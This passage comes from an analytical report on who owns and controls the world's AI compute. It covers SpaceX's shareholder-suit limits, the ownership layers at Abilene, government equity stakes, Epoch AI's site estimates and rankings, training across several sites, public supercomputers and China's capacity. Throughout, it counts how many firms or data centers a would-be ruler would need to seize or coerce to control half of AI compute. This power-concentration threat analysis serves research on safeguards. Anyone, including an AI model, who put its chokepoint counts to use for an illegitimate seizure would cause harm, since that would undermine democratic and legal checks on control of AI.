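Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in the company's interest and not their own. Courts give directors wide latitude on business questions, but that latitude doesn't cover knowingly breaking the law. If directors breach their duties, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. A controlling shareholder who uses that control to harm the company can also face such a suit.

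These protections are much weaker at SpaceX than at most public companies. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX set the minimum at 3 percent, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, so hardly anyone other than Musk could sue without joining with other shareholders. A federal district court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company. Disputes with shareholders also go to a specialized Texas business court or to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* points out that the arbitration provision does not bar derivative suits, which makes the 3 percent rule the main obstacle to them.

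A shareholder who is allowed to sue must then overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted in good faith. Under Texas law, that requires proof of fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Helping someone take power illegally would very likely meet that test. The bigger problem is that a lawsuit can take years. A shareholder sued in 2018 over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, and the Delaware Supreme Court did not rule until December 2025. Judges can freeze a transaction within days when the harm would be hard to undo, but a freeze works only while people still obey judges.

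### One owner, several companies

Pressure on a founder can also reach companies uninvolved in the dispute. In 2024 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court clashed with Musk over misinformation on the social network X. The court ordered internet providers to block X and froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, although X and SpaceX were then separate companies. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brazil eventually took $3.3 million from the two companies. SpaceX warns in its filing that governments may take similar action again, lawfully or not.

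The sum was trivial for Musk, but a government had treated two companies as one because he controlled both. A capture count should sometimes do the same. Musk also runs Tesla, which has its own AI chips, so SpaceX and Tesla would be one capture for someone able to coerce him. But Tesla has too few chips to change the totals, and Musk has far less voting power there than at SpaceX.

### The layers of one campus

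A large campus depends on companies that own no chips, as well as on the company that owns them. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, involves several such companies. As the partners described the project in 2025, the energy company Lancium provided the land, and Crusoe, a data center developer, put up the buildings in a joint venture with investment funds, including some managed by Blue Owl. JPMorgan lent much of the money. Oracle leased the buildings, filled them with Nvidia chips and rented the computing power to OpenAI.

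| Layer | At Abilene | What it can block | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Lancium; Crusoe and its investors | Construction of new buildings; occupation after a lease ends or the occupant defaults | Run the chips |
| Electricity | Power suppliers and the grid operator | All computing, if supply stops | Choose who uses the chips |
| Lenders | JPMorgan and others | Further loans; after a default, the borrower's control of the property | Give orders from day to day |
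| Chip owner | Oracle | Any use of the chips by others, subject to contracts | Supply a frontier model |
| Cloud operator | Oracle | A customer's access | Use the site without staff and power |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Use of its models and payment of rent | Rent out the chips against the owner's wishes |

Most of these powers come from contracts, which restrict when a party may use them. A lender that has received every payment on time has little control over what runs on the chips. Lenders to a project like this usually lend to a financing vehicle, a company that exists only to own the project. If the vehicle stops paying, they can take over its property, but they often promise in advance to let an occupant stay as long as it pays. Even after a default, lenders at Abilene would get the buildings but not the chips, which belong to a different company.

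The number of parties a ruler needs depends on whether the aim is to stop the campus or to use it. The cloud operator, the chip owner or the power supplier could each stop it alone. To use it, a ruler needs active help from the operator and from someone with a model, and everyone else must not interfere. As an invented example, if five parties each had an independent one in five chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would be 0.8^5, or about a third. But if the same government could threaten all five, their decisions would not be independent, and the additional parties would provide much less protection than this calculation implies.

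Other campuses have fewer parties. At Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, funds managed by Blue Owl agreed in 2025 to take 80 percent of the venture that owns the buildings, and Meta leases them back. Meta both operates the campus and uses its computing power, roles that Oracle and OpenAI divide at Abilene. Chip operators are a better guide than building owners to who could hand over the compute, so Hyperion is better counted under Meta than under Blue Owl.

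Counting by financier also shows more concentration than counting by chip operator, because Blue Owl's funds have a stake in both campuses and no operator runs both. A ruler who controlled Blue Owl could delay expansion at two of the largest projects in the country but could not use any of the chips there.

It can be hard to tell who owns the chips. Oracle (2026) told investors in March that in some of its large AI contracts the customer pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, and in others the customer buys the chips and supplies them to Oracle. The two arrangements totaled $75 billion by June, according to that month's earnings release (Oracle, 2026). If the customer owns the chips, whoever captures Oracle can operate them but doesn't own them. Operating them is what matters in a quick seizure, though ownership might matter more in a long legal dispute.

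### Tenants with unusual boards

OpenAI and Anthropic have set up their boards so that investors don't have final control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business, though it held only about 26 percent of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. Most of the same people sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business, so anyone trying to capture both would not have faced two separate groups of people.

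Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, cannot outvote the trustees on their own. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust makes a takeover harder but does not rule it out. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

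Formal control over an AI developer may not give much power if its staff disagree. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than nine in ten employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned while most of the directors left. It's unclear how reassuring this is, since the employees were defending their chief executive and might have been less united against an order from him.

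If a ruler captured OpenAI with its staff and models intact, the chips would still belong to other companies. Microsoft or Oracle could suspend the service, claim a breach of contract, or refuse to renew. Control of OpenAI would nevertheless be very valuable, because the ruler would gain its models and the people who understand them, and the chips' owners might not quickly notice the takeover.

Tenants also depend on their funders. SpaceX warns that some of its compute customers may lose money and need outside capital to meet their obligations. Investors who stopped funding such a customer could end its lease without controlling a data center, and the chips would return to their owner. Pressuring investors might therefore help someone deny compute to a developer, but it would be a poor way to gain the use of that compute.

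### The government as a shareholder

A government can also gain influence over companies gradually, by becoming a part owner. In August 2025 the US government took 433 million shares in the chip maker Intel, a 9.9 percent stake, and became its largest shareholder. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, notes that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants that Intel had already been promised. In June 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counted roughly 20 companies in which the government had a stake, including warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and "golden" shares, which typically carry a veto over certain decisions. By November the government had stakes in 40 companies, in fields such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

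The Intel stake gave the government little formal power, because it came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the company may not have consented freely. Klaassen calls the government's stakes "bids for control" and contrasts them with earlier bailouts, which rescued failing companies and were meant to be temporary. Neither Klaassen nor Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, names any of the largest owners of AI compute as part of this portfolio.

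That could change. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months, and in April OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund. Under that approach, the industry would offer the public a share, whereas Sanders would take it by law.

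Supporters mainly want the public to share in the gains. Sanders argued that the trillions of dollars AI creates should improve everyone's life, and Trump spoke of making Americans partners in the revolution. Critics raise different objections. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government and could end in Chinese-style social control. Several senators gave their views in interviews for *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026). Angus King said that a government with a stake in a company would have a conflict of interest whenever it considered a rule that might reduce the company's profits. Tim Kaine worried that companies without government money would expect to lose public contracts to those that had it. Mike Rounds did not want to be tied to one company when a better one might come along. Josh Hawley opposed "big government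 owning Big Tech" but was warmer toward a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

None of these plans for AI companies had become law by mid-June. Sanders was still working on his legislation, which faced plenty of skepticism in Congress. Trump had expressed interest but hadn't settled terms, and OpenAI's idea was still a proposal. But the administration's existing portfolio has grown, which shows that it can acquire stakes one company at a time without a law like the one Sanders wants.

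Owning half of a company's stock does not always give the owner half of the votes. If Meta, for example, had to issue Class A shares until a public fund owned half of the company, the fund would have about 31 percent of the votes and Zuckerberg, who now has a majority, would have about 42 percent. At a company with one vote per share, the same transfer would give the fund half of the votes, enough to block any proposal that needs a majority and, with a few other shareholders' support, to choose the board.

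For a seizure, the most important detail of any such plan is who would cast the fund's votes. If the president could appoint and dismiss the fund's managers, a single office could influence the boards of all the leading AI companies, and firms that would now have to be captured separately might be captured together. A ruler would have more people to win over if the fund had trustees whom the president could not dismiss, or if citizens could direct its votes.

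## How many sites hold the largest AI machines?

Epoch AI's list of AI data centers now has 99 sites, which together hold somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute. The five largest hold about 14 percent. A ruler who wanted to seize half of the world's AI compute by occupying data centers would need every operating site on the list and some unlisted ones, whereas three or four firms together own that much.

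Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated held about 15 percent of the world's compute. The hub covered 75 sites by August 2026 and 99 by November 30. A site count based on it depends on how Epoch AI estimates each site's size and on how much it has missed.

### From satellite images to chips

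Companies seldom disclose how large their data centers are, but they can hardly hide the cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and modern AI sites need so much cooling equipment that it stands on the roofs or beside the buildings, where satellites photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate IT power, the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware:

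IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Permits provide a check on the model, because backup generators pollute the air and so companies must usually declare how many they install. For one Google building, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and a permit implied almost exactly the same amount.

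The next step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the memory, networking and ordinary processors in the same servers as the AI chips. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

When a company discloses its chips, the calculation can start from the chip count instead. SpaceX told investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2, its newer campus near Memphis, had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and drew about 210 megawatts of server power. Multiplying that power by an IT overhead of 1.14 gives 239 megawatts. Each processor equals about 2.53 H100s, so the cluster had about 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the cooling equipment in satellite images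 suggested a similar size.

Most estimates are less certain than that. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which uses a different type of equipment, and got 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, so Epoch AI relies on other evidence for them.

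Start dates are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counts two buildings at that Indiana campus as operating from October 19, because data centers there tend to start about five months after the roof is finished. The estimate also allows some extra time for visible delays. Such estimates can be far off. In June, Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio at 760,000 H100e, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), updated in October, gives 419,000 for the same period, because several buildings that looked complete were not yet running.

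### The largest sites in November 2026

At the start of November, New Carlisle had the most IT power, about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene with 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By November 30 Colossus 2 had grown by another 300 megawatts and taken first place. Epoch AI then listed these five as the largest by compute:

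| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power, MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but only third by compute because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest. The last three sites are so close in size that their order means little.

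The next site is probably a Google campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, which Epoch AI had estimated at 637,000 H100e a few days earlier. The six largest sites therefore have six different owners. Anyone who seized all six would be in conflict with all five hyperscalers and SpaceX, and would still not capture most of each hyperscaler's chips.

Much larger campuses are under construction. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, New Carlisle 1,925, a Stargate campus in New Mexico 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Some of these will use later chips that do far more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million H100e at Hyperion, nearly three times what Colossus 2 has now.

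### Counting the sites

On June 11, Epoch AI published a table of past estimates and projections of each site's capacity. It lists 39 operating sites with a combined 7.7 million H100e, using each site's latest value up to that date. This count excludes a row labeled as a test, whose figures duplicate those of Google's Omaha site.

Half of that total is 3.85 million H100e. The seven largest sites had 3.65 million and the eight largest had 3.93 million, so the capture count was eight. With Epoch AI's projections for the next three weeks, when several big campuses were due to expand, seven sites just reach half. The correction to Prometheus and a later cut to the estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site together raise the June count to nine.

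Epoch AI's headline figures do not include the total compute of all 99 sites, so a count for late November has to rely on more indirect evidence. Globaia (2026), which turned Epoch AI's data into an interactive chart, put the 86 sites listed on September 1 at 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 gigawatts. At that ratio, about 1,050 H100e per megawatt, the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites would come to about 16.5 million H100e.

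The six largest sites have 5.5 million of that, or a third. Reaching half takes another 2.8 million. If no other site is larger than Pryor, that requires at least five more sites, for a total of eleven. The count is about seventeen based on the latest published figures for the other large sites, many of which date from June. Sites that have expanded since June, or that Epoch AI has added since then, could lower it. The November count is therefore probably between eleven and seventeen.

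The count rose from about eight mainly because Epoch AI found more sites. When Epoch published the June table, it estimated that the table covered only 26 percent of the world's AI compute as of the end of March. A longer list includes more mid-sized campuses, which raise the total, so it takes more sites to reach half of it.

Errors in the estimates also bias the count slightly downward. A site that Epoch AI overestimates is more likely to appear among the largest, as Prometheus did in June, so the top sites in any such ranking tend to be smaller than estimated.

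### What the list leaves out

Eleven to seventeen sites hold half of tracked compute, but tracked compute is itself only 46 percent of the world's on Epoch AI's central estimate, and could be as little as 30 percent or as much as 79. The effect on a site count is large:

| Share of world compute on the list | Held by the five largest sites | Held by the sites with half of tracked compute | Sites needed for half of world compute |
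|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 15% | Every listed site and about 105 others |
| 46% | 14% | 23% | Every listed site and about 14 others |
| 79% | 23% | 40% | At least 14 listed sites, probably more than 20 |

The counts of other sites assume 100 megawatts each, or about 105,000 H100e. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller, which would make the true counts higher. For the last row, half of world compute would be 63 percent of tracked compute, or 10.4 million H100e. Twenty sites could supply that only if the seventh to the twentieth averaged 350,000 H100e, but only two of those sites exceed that size in the published figures.

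So there are at least several times as many sites as firms, even if the list is nearly complete. Under Epoch AI's central estimate, there are likely around a hundred sites.

### Which owners have the missing sites

The missing compute is unevenly spread among owners. The June table shows how much of each company's compute Epoch AI had located at the end of 2025, which one can compare with its separate estimates of how many chips each company owned:

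| Owner | Operating sites, June 2026 | H100e at those sites | Share of the owner's chips located, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 | 1.70 million | 19% |
| Meta | 4 | 1.30 million (0.96 million after correction) | 12% |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1.29 million | 23% |
| Amazon | 3 | 1.07 million | 27% |
| SpaceX | 2 | 0.84 million | about 100% |
| Oracle | 2 | 0.59 million | 28% |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 0.21 million | 5% |
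| Others, or owner unknown | 7 | 0.70 million | – |

The shares are rough, and slightly too low for companies with many chips in transit or awaiting installation, but the difference between SpaceX and the rest is too big for that to explain. Two campuses account for all the AI chips that SpaceX is thought to have owned at the end of last year, so capturing them would have been much the same as capturing the firm. The hyperscalers keep most of their chips at sites that the June table did not include. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and these companies had been building data centers for many years by then.

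A company's senior managers know about all its sites, including those that outsiders have not found. Someone who controlled Google's management could therefore direct all of its chips, including the unlisted four fifths. Occupying Google's thirteen listed sites would not give control of those unlisted chips, and it would warn staff at the other sites.

Google owns more AI chips than anyone else in the world, but it had none of the six largest sites in June. Its listed sites had an average of 131,000 H100e, compared with about 420,000 for SpaceX's and 360,000 for Amazon's. This is changing as its Pryor campus grows, from 18,000 H100e in October 2025 to 310,000 in May and 637,000 in late November.

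In June, 35 of the 39 operating sites on the list were in the United States and had 93 percent of tracked compute. The other four were in Malaysia, China, Indonesia and Portugal. By late November, Texas had 15 of the 99 listed sites, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each.

This probably overstates the American share, since the United States accounts for only 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. If the June proportions still hold, Epoch AI has located about 60 percent of American compute but only about a tenth of the rest of the world's. Only three of the 86 sites on the September list were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The Chinese sites that Epoch AI has examined are fairly small. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

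A count for a single country might therefore be more reliable than a world count, but it would still be far from complete and would not cover other countries.

### Whether larger campuses lower the count

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. SpaceX opened Colossus 1 with about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had nearly fifteen times that capacity 27 months later, which is the same pace. When Epoch AI simulated errors in its data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months, because chips have become more efficient.

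The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the computing power of the largest site. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the other large sites grew as fast as the largest and nobody opened new ones, each would hold a rising share of the total, and a seizure would need to capture fewer sites.

But companies keep opening new ones. The June table allows a comparison over time with the same set of sites, so that the growth of the list does not distort it:

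| Date | Operating sites | Tracked H100e | Sites for half | Sites for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 29 | 3.8 million | 7 | 12 |
| June 11, 2026 | 39 | 7.7 million | 8 | 18 |
| April 2028 (projected) | 50 | 29.5 million | 7 | 15 |

The number of sites that hold half of total capacity barely changes while that capacity rises almost eightfold. But of the seven sites that together hold half the capacity projected for 2028, only New Carlisle was operating in June. A ruler's list of targets would therefore go out of date within two years.

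The projection leaves out six sites with no future capacity in the June table, including Stargate New Mexico, and it can't include campuses not yet announced. Its dates are also probably too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, by July 2026. New Carlisle did so about two months late and Colossus 2 about four months late, while Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were apparently still below one gigawatt at the end of November. The June table listed an expansion of Amazon's Madison campus in Mississippi for this September, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) now gives early 2028. Colossus 2, however, has slightly exceeded the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI forecast for it a year ago.

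The number of sites needed to capture a small share of world compute may have fallen. In November 2025, capturing 15 percent took ten or eleven sites. A year later the six largest were enough if the list covers 46 percent of world compute, but if it covers only 30 percent, the count was eleven or more and had not fallen. So there is some evidence that the very largest campuses hold a larger share of world compute than before, but hardly any that a ruler could now capture half of it with fewer sites.

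### Machines that span several sites

A site is a natural unit for someone who wants to occupy buildings, but one machine may span several sites. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was connecting its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a dedicated network so that they could train one model together. On Epoch AI's latest published figures, Atlanta has 769,000 H100e and Wisconsin about 450,000. Counted separately, they are fifth and about eighth on the list, but together they would be the second largest machine, behind Colossus 2.

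In each training step, the model processes a batch of data, and the software calculates how every weight should change to improve the result, then applies the changes. Chips that share one copy of the model have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step, so they need extremely fast connections and usually sit close together. Two distant campuses can avoid most of that traffic between them if each keeps a complete copy of the model. Each campus processes part of the batch, and they combine their proposed changes before the next step.

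In a hypothetical case, campuses jointly training a model with a trillion weights would send two terabytes per exchange, at two bytes for each weight's proposed change. A connection of 10 terabits per second sends that in 1.6 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds at most 8 percent to the training time, and less if the campuses start sending results before the step ends. Distance matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds. The company mainly needs enough fiber, and software that can handle one campus falling behind.

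This arrangement makes capturing one campus less decisive. If Wisconsin stopped, Atlanta would still have a complete copy of the model and 63 percent of the chips, and could finish the run, taking about 1.6 times as long. To stop the run, a ruler would have to take both campuses or the company that directs them. If the campuses instead held different parts of the model, losing either would halt the work until engineers rearranged it.

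Amazon has also spread one cluster over a wide area. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that in October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, which extends over three states. Amazon's cloud chief said that month that about 500,000 of the chips were in Indiana, so the largest campus had about half of the cluster. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a single model on all the chips. Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites than training one, since separate copies can answer different users without exchanging data.

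Google seems to have the most experience of training across sites. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, called Google the master of the technique and excluded it when they ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster. A ranking of individual sites therefore understates what Google can do. Its thirteen listed sites had 1.7 million H100e in June, more than twice as much as any single campus had at the time. Google may not be able to use all of them for one training run, but it needs a giant campus less than its competitors do.

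A listed site can also contain more than one machine, since its buildings may not share a network. Prometheus consists of weatherproof tents, rented space in other companies' data centers and conventional buildings, spread along the length of a business park, so occupying it would be more like occupying several sites than one. Colossus 2 has three users, each presumably running its own work there.

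A ruler who wants to stop frontier training would therefore be safer treating all of a company's linked sites as one machine that keeps working until most of them have been captured. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast suggests that such links will matter more. If the trend continued, the largest training run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100e, a million more than the largest campus has today.

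## How much compute lies with governments, universities and other countries?

Governments and universities outside China probably own less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Countries other than the United States host more than a quarter of it, but American companies own some of those chips and designed nearly all of the ones outside China. The US government could reach between 78 and 90 percent of the total through its territory and American parent companies. The largest single part of the remainder is in China.

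### From government laboratories to companies

Public institutions used to own the leading machines. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for the US Department of Energy with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with more than fifty times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 percent.

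According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, total public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. Governments bought their early machines mainly for scientific research. Companies needed increasingly large machines to train models, and then many more to serve users.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe its overall distribution is broadly representative, but it probably overstates the public share, because public laboratories announce their machines, while Google, the largest owner of compute, hardly publicizes where it installs its TPUs. If the dataset included every public machine, a public share of 20 percent in the dataset would be 2 to 4 percent of the world total.

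The size of individual public machines also suggests that the public share is low. The world had about 6.7 million H100e at the start of 2025. Even a 10 percent public share would have been 670,000 H100e, or about fifteen machines the size of El Capitan, then the largest known public machine.

### Public machines beside one commercial campus

El Capitan belongs to the US Department of Energy, which uses it mainly for nuclear weapons research. It has about 44,000 AMD processors, each with almost the same 8-bit peak speed as an H100. The three leading European machines use Nvidia's GH200, which counts as one H100e because it contains an H100-class chip.

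| Machine | Operator | Owner or main funder | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | US Department of Energy | about 44,000 | 3.0% |
| JUPITER | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | EU, with German federal and state money | about 24,000 | 1.6% |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | ETH Zurich, with Swiss federal money | about 10,800 | 0.7% |
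| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | UK government | about 5,400 | 0.4% |

Together the four have about 84,000 H100e, less than 6 percent of the 1,475,000 at Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest campus. Tripling that total to allow for the Energy Department's other machines and dozens of smaller centers around the world would bring it to a sixth of Colossus 2. That would be about 0.7 percent of the world total, which is roughly 36 million H100e if Epoch AI's central estimate of its coverage is right. El Capitan now has about a thirtieth of the performance of the largest company machine. In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, it had a little under a quarter.

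Universities also get compute through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives researchers time on machines that universities and national laboratories own, and cloud credits from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Researchers would therefore lose part of this compute if someone seized those companies.

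The Energy Department's next machines will also depend more on the private sector. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e, nearly six times as much as El Capitan. It would involve Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers, in what had been a purely public resource.

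### National projects outside the United States

Several governments have announced national AI projects that would be far larger than the public scientific supercomputers. Little of their planned capacity is known to be running.

| Project | Who owns the chips | Known to be operating | Announced or projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, an Abu Dhabi company | None in November 2025 | 250,000 H100e around December 2026; 2 million by January 2028 |
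| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, part of the state's Public Investment Fund | No independent estimate | Part of about 3.5 GW of Saudi projects |
| EU gigafactories | Consortia of companies with public money | None | About 100,000 chips each |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 chips in late 2025 | Further purchases, besides 5 GW of other Indian projects |

The figures for Stargate UAE come from Epoch AI's June table, and some other projections in that table have proved months too early. If the first stage did open on time, it would have about six times the combined capacity of JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI.

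G42 owns the campus, but OpenAI is its tenant and would operate it with Oracle under the 2025 plan. The chips need American export licenses. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100e per company. That is well short of what the first stage of Stargate UAE needs, so the project's growth depends on further licenses.

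The gigawatt figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast also lists a 5 GW plan in the UAE, and says multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be less likely to be completed than those in the United States or Europe.

India's national program leaves the government with few chips of its own, because the state pays part of the rent for researchers and startups to use chips owned by private cloud companies. If all 38,000 chips in the program were H100s, they would make up about 0.1% of world compute.

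Europe's gigafactories are still only planned. *Europe 2031* estimates that the continent has about 5 percent of AI compute now and will have around 2 GW by the end of 2026. Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that in June 2026 the European Commission proposed to bar Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the most sensitive government contracts and to triple the EU's data center capacity within seven years. That is growth of 17 percent a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone.

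### Who owns the sites abroad

A data center on foreign soil may still answer to an American company. The four operating sites abroad in Epoch AI's June table differ in this respect:

- DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had 280,000 H100e. The table does not name the owner of the chips.
- Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China had 130,000, an estimate that Epoch AI later reduced.
- Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000.
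- The Sines campus in Portugal had 32,000, which the British company Nscale owns and Microsoft rents.

Zhangbei is the only one of the four that definitely has both an owner and a user from outside the United States. The list misses a lot of foreign compute, even though Epoch AI sets a lower size threshold for sites abroad to balance its coverage.

Most countries have no data center suitable for advanced AI development. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites University of Oxford research that found such data centers in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. A country that rents AI compute from these companies may have none it could keep using in a crisis.

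### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute vary because only some include smuggled or rented chips. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, roughly a third of the country's total, which would put that total near 2 million.

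The Chinese government publishes its own figure for the country's AI computing power, in petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). It was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had passed 2.45 million, according to *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. An H100 performs just under one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if the official figures are measured at that precision, they equal about 1.6 million and 2.5 million H100e.

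ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar number in two ways. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got 2.7 million H100e. Another estimated the demand from Chinese AI services and got 2.8 million, but acknowledged a lot of guesswork. That guesswork makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks, but a Chinese total of 2 to 3 million H100e fits all of these estimates reasonably well.

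Smuggling could push it higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be over a million H100e if all of them were H100s, and more if some were newer chips, which provide more compute per watt.

### The Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's November study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that the campus runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three quarters of an H100's speed, so the estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

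Colossus 2 has expanded since the study, so Horinger now has about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, down from 7 percent. Horinger's smaller power supply explains only part of the gap. Its Huawei chips are also less efficient, providing about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 104,000 H100e in late December and 141,000 in early 2028. Even the 2028 figure is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

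Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China's compute therefore seems to be spread over many medium-sized sites. If the country has 2 million H100e and its largest sites have about 100,000 each, seizing half of its compute would require capturing at least ten sites.

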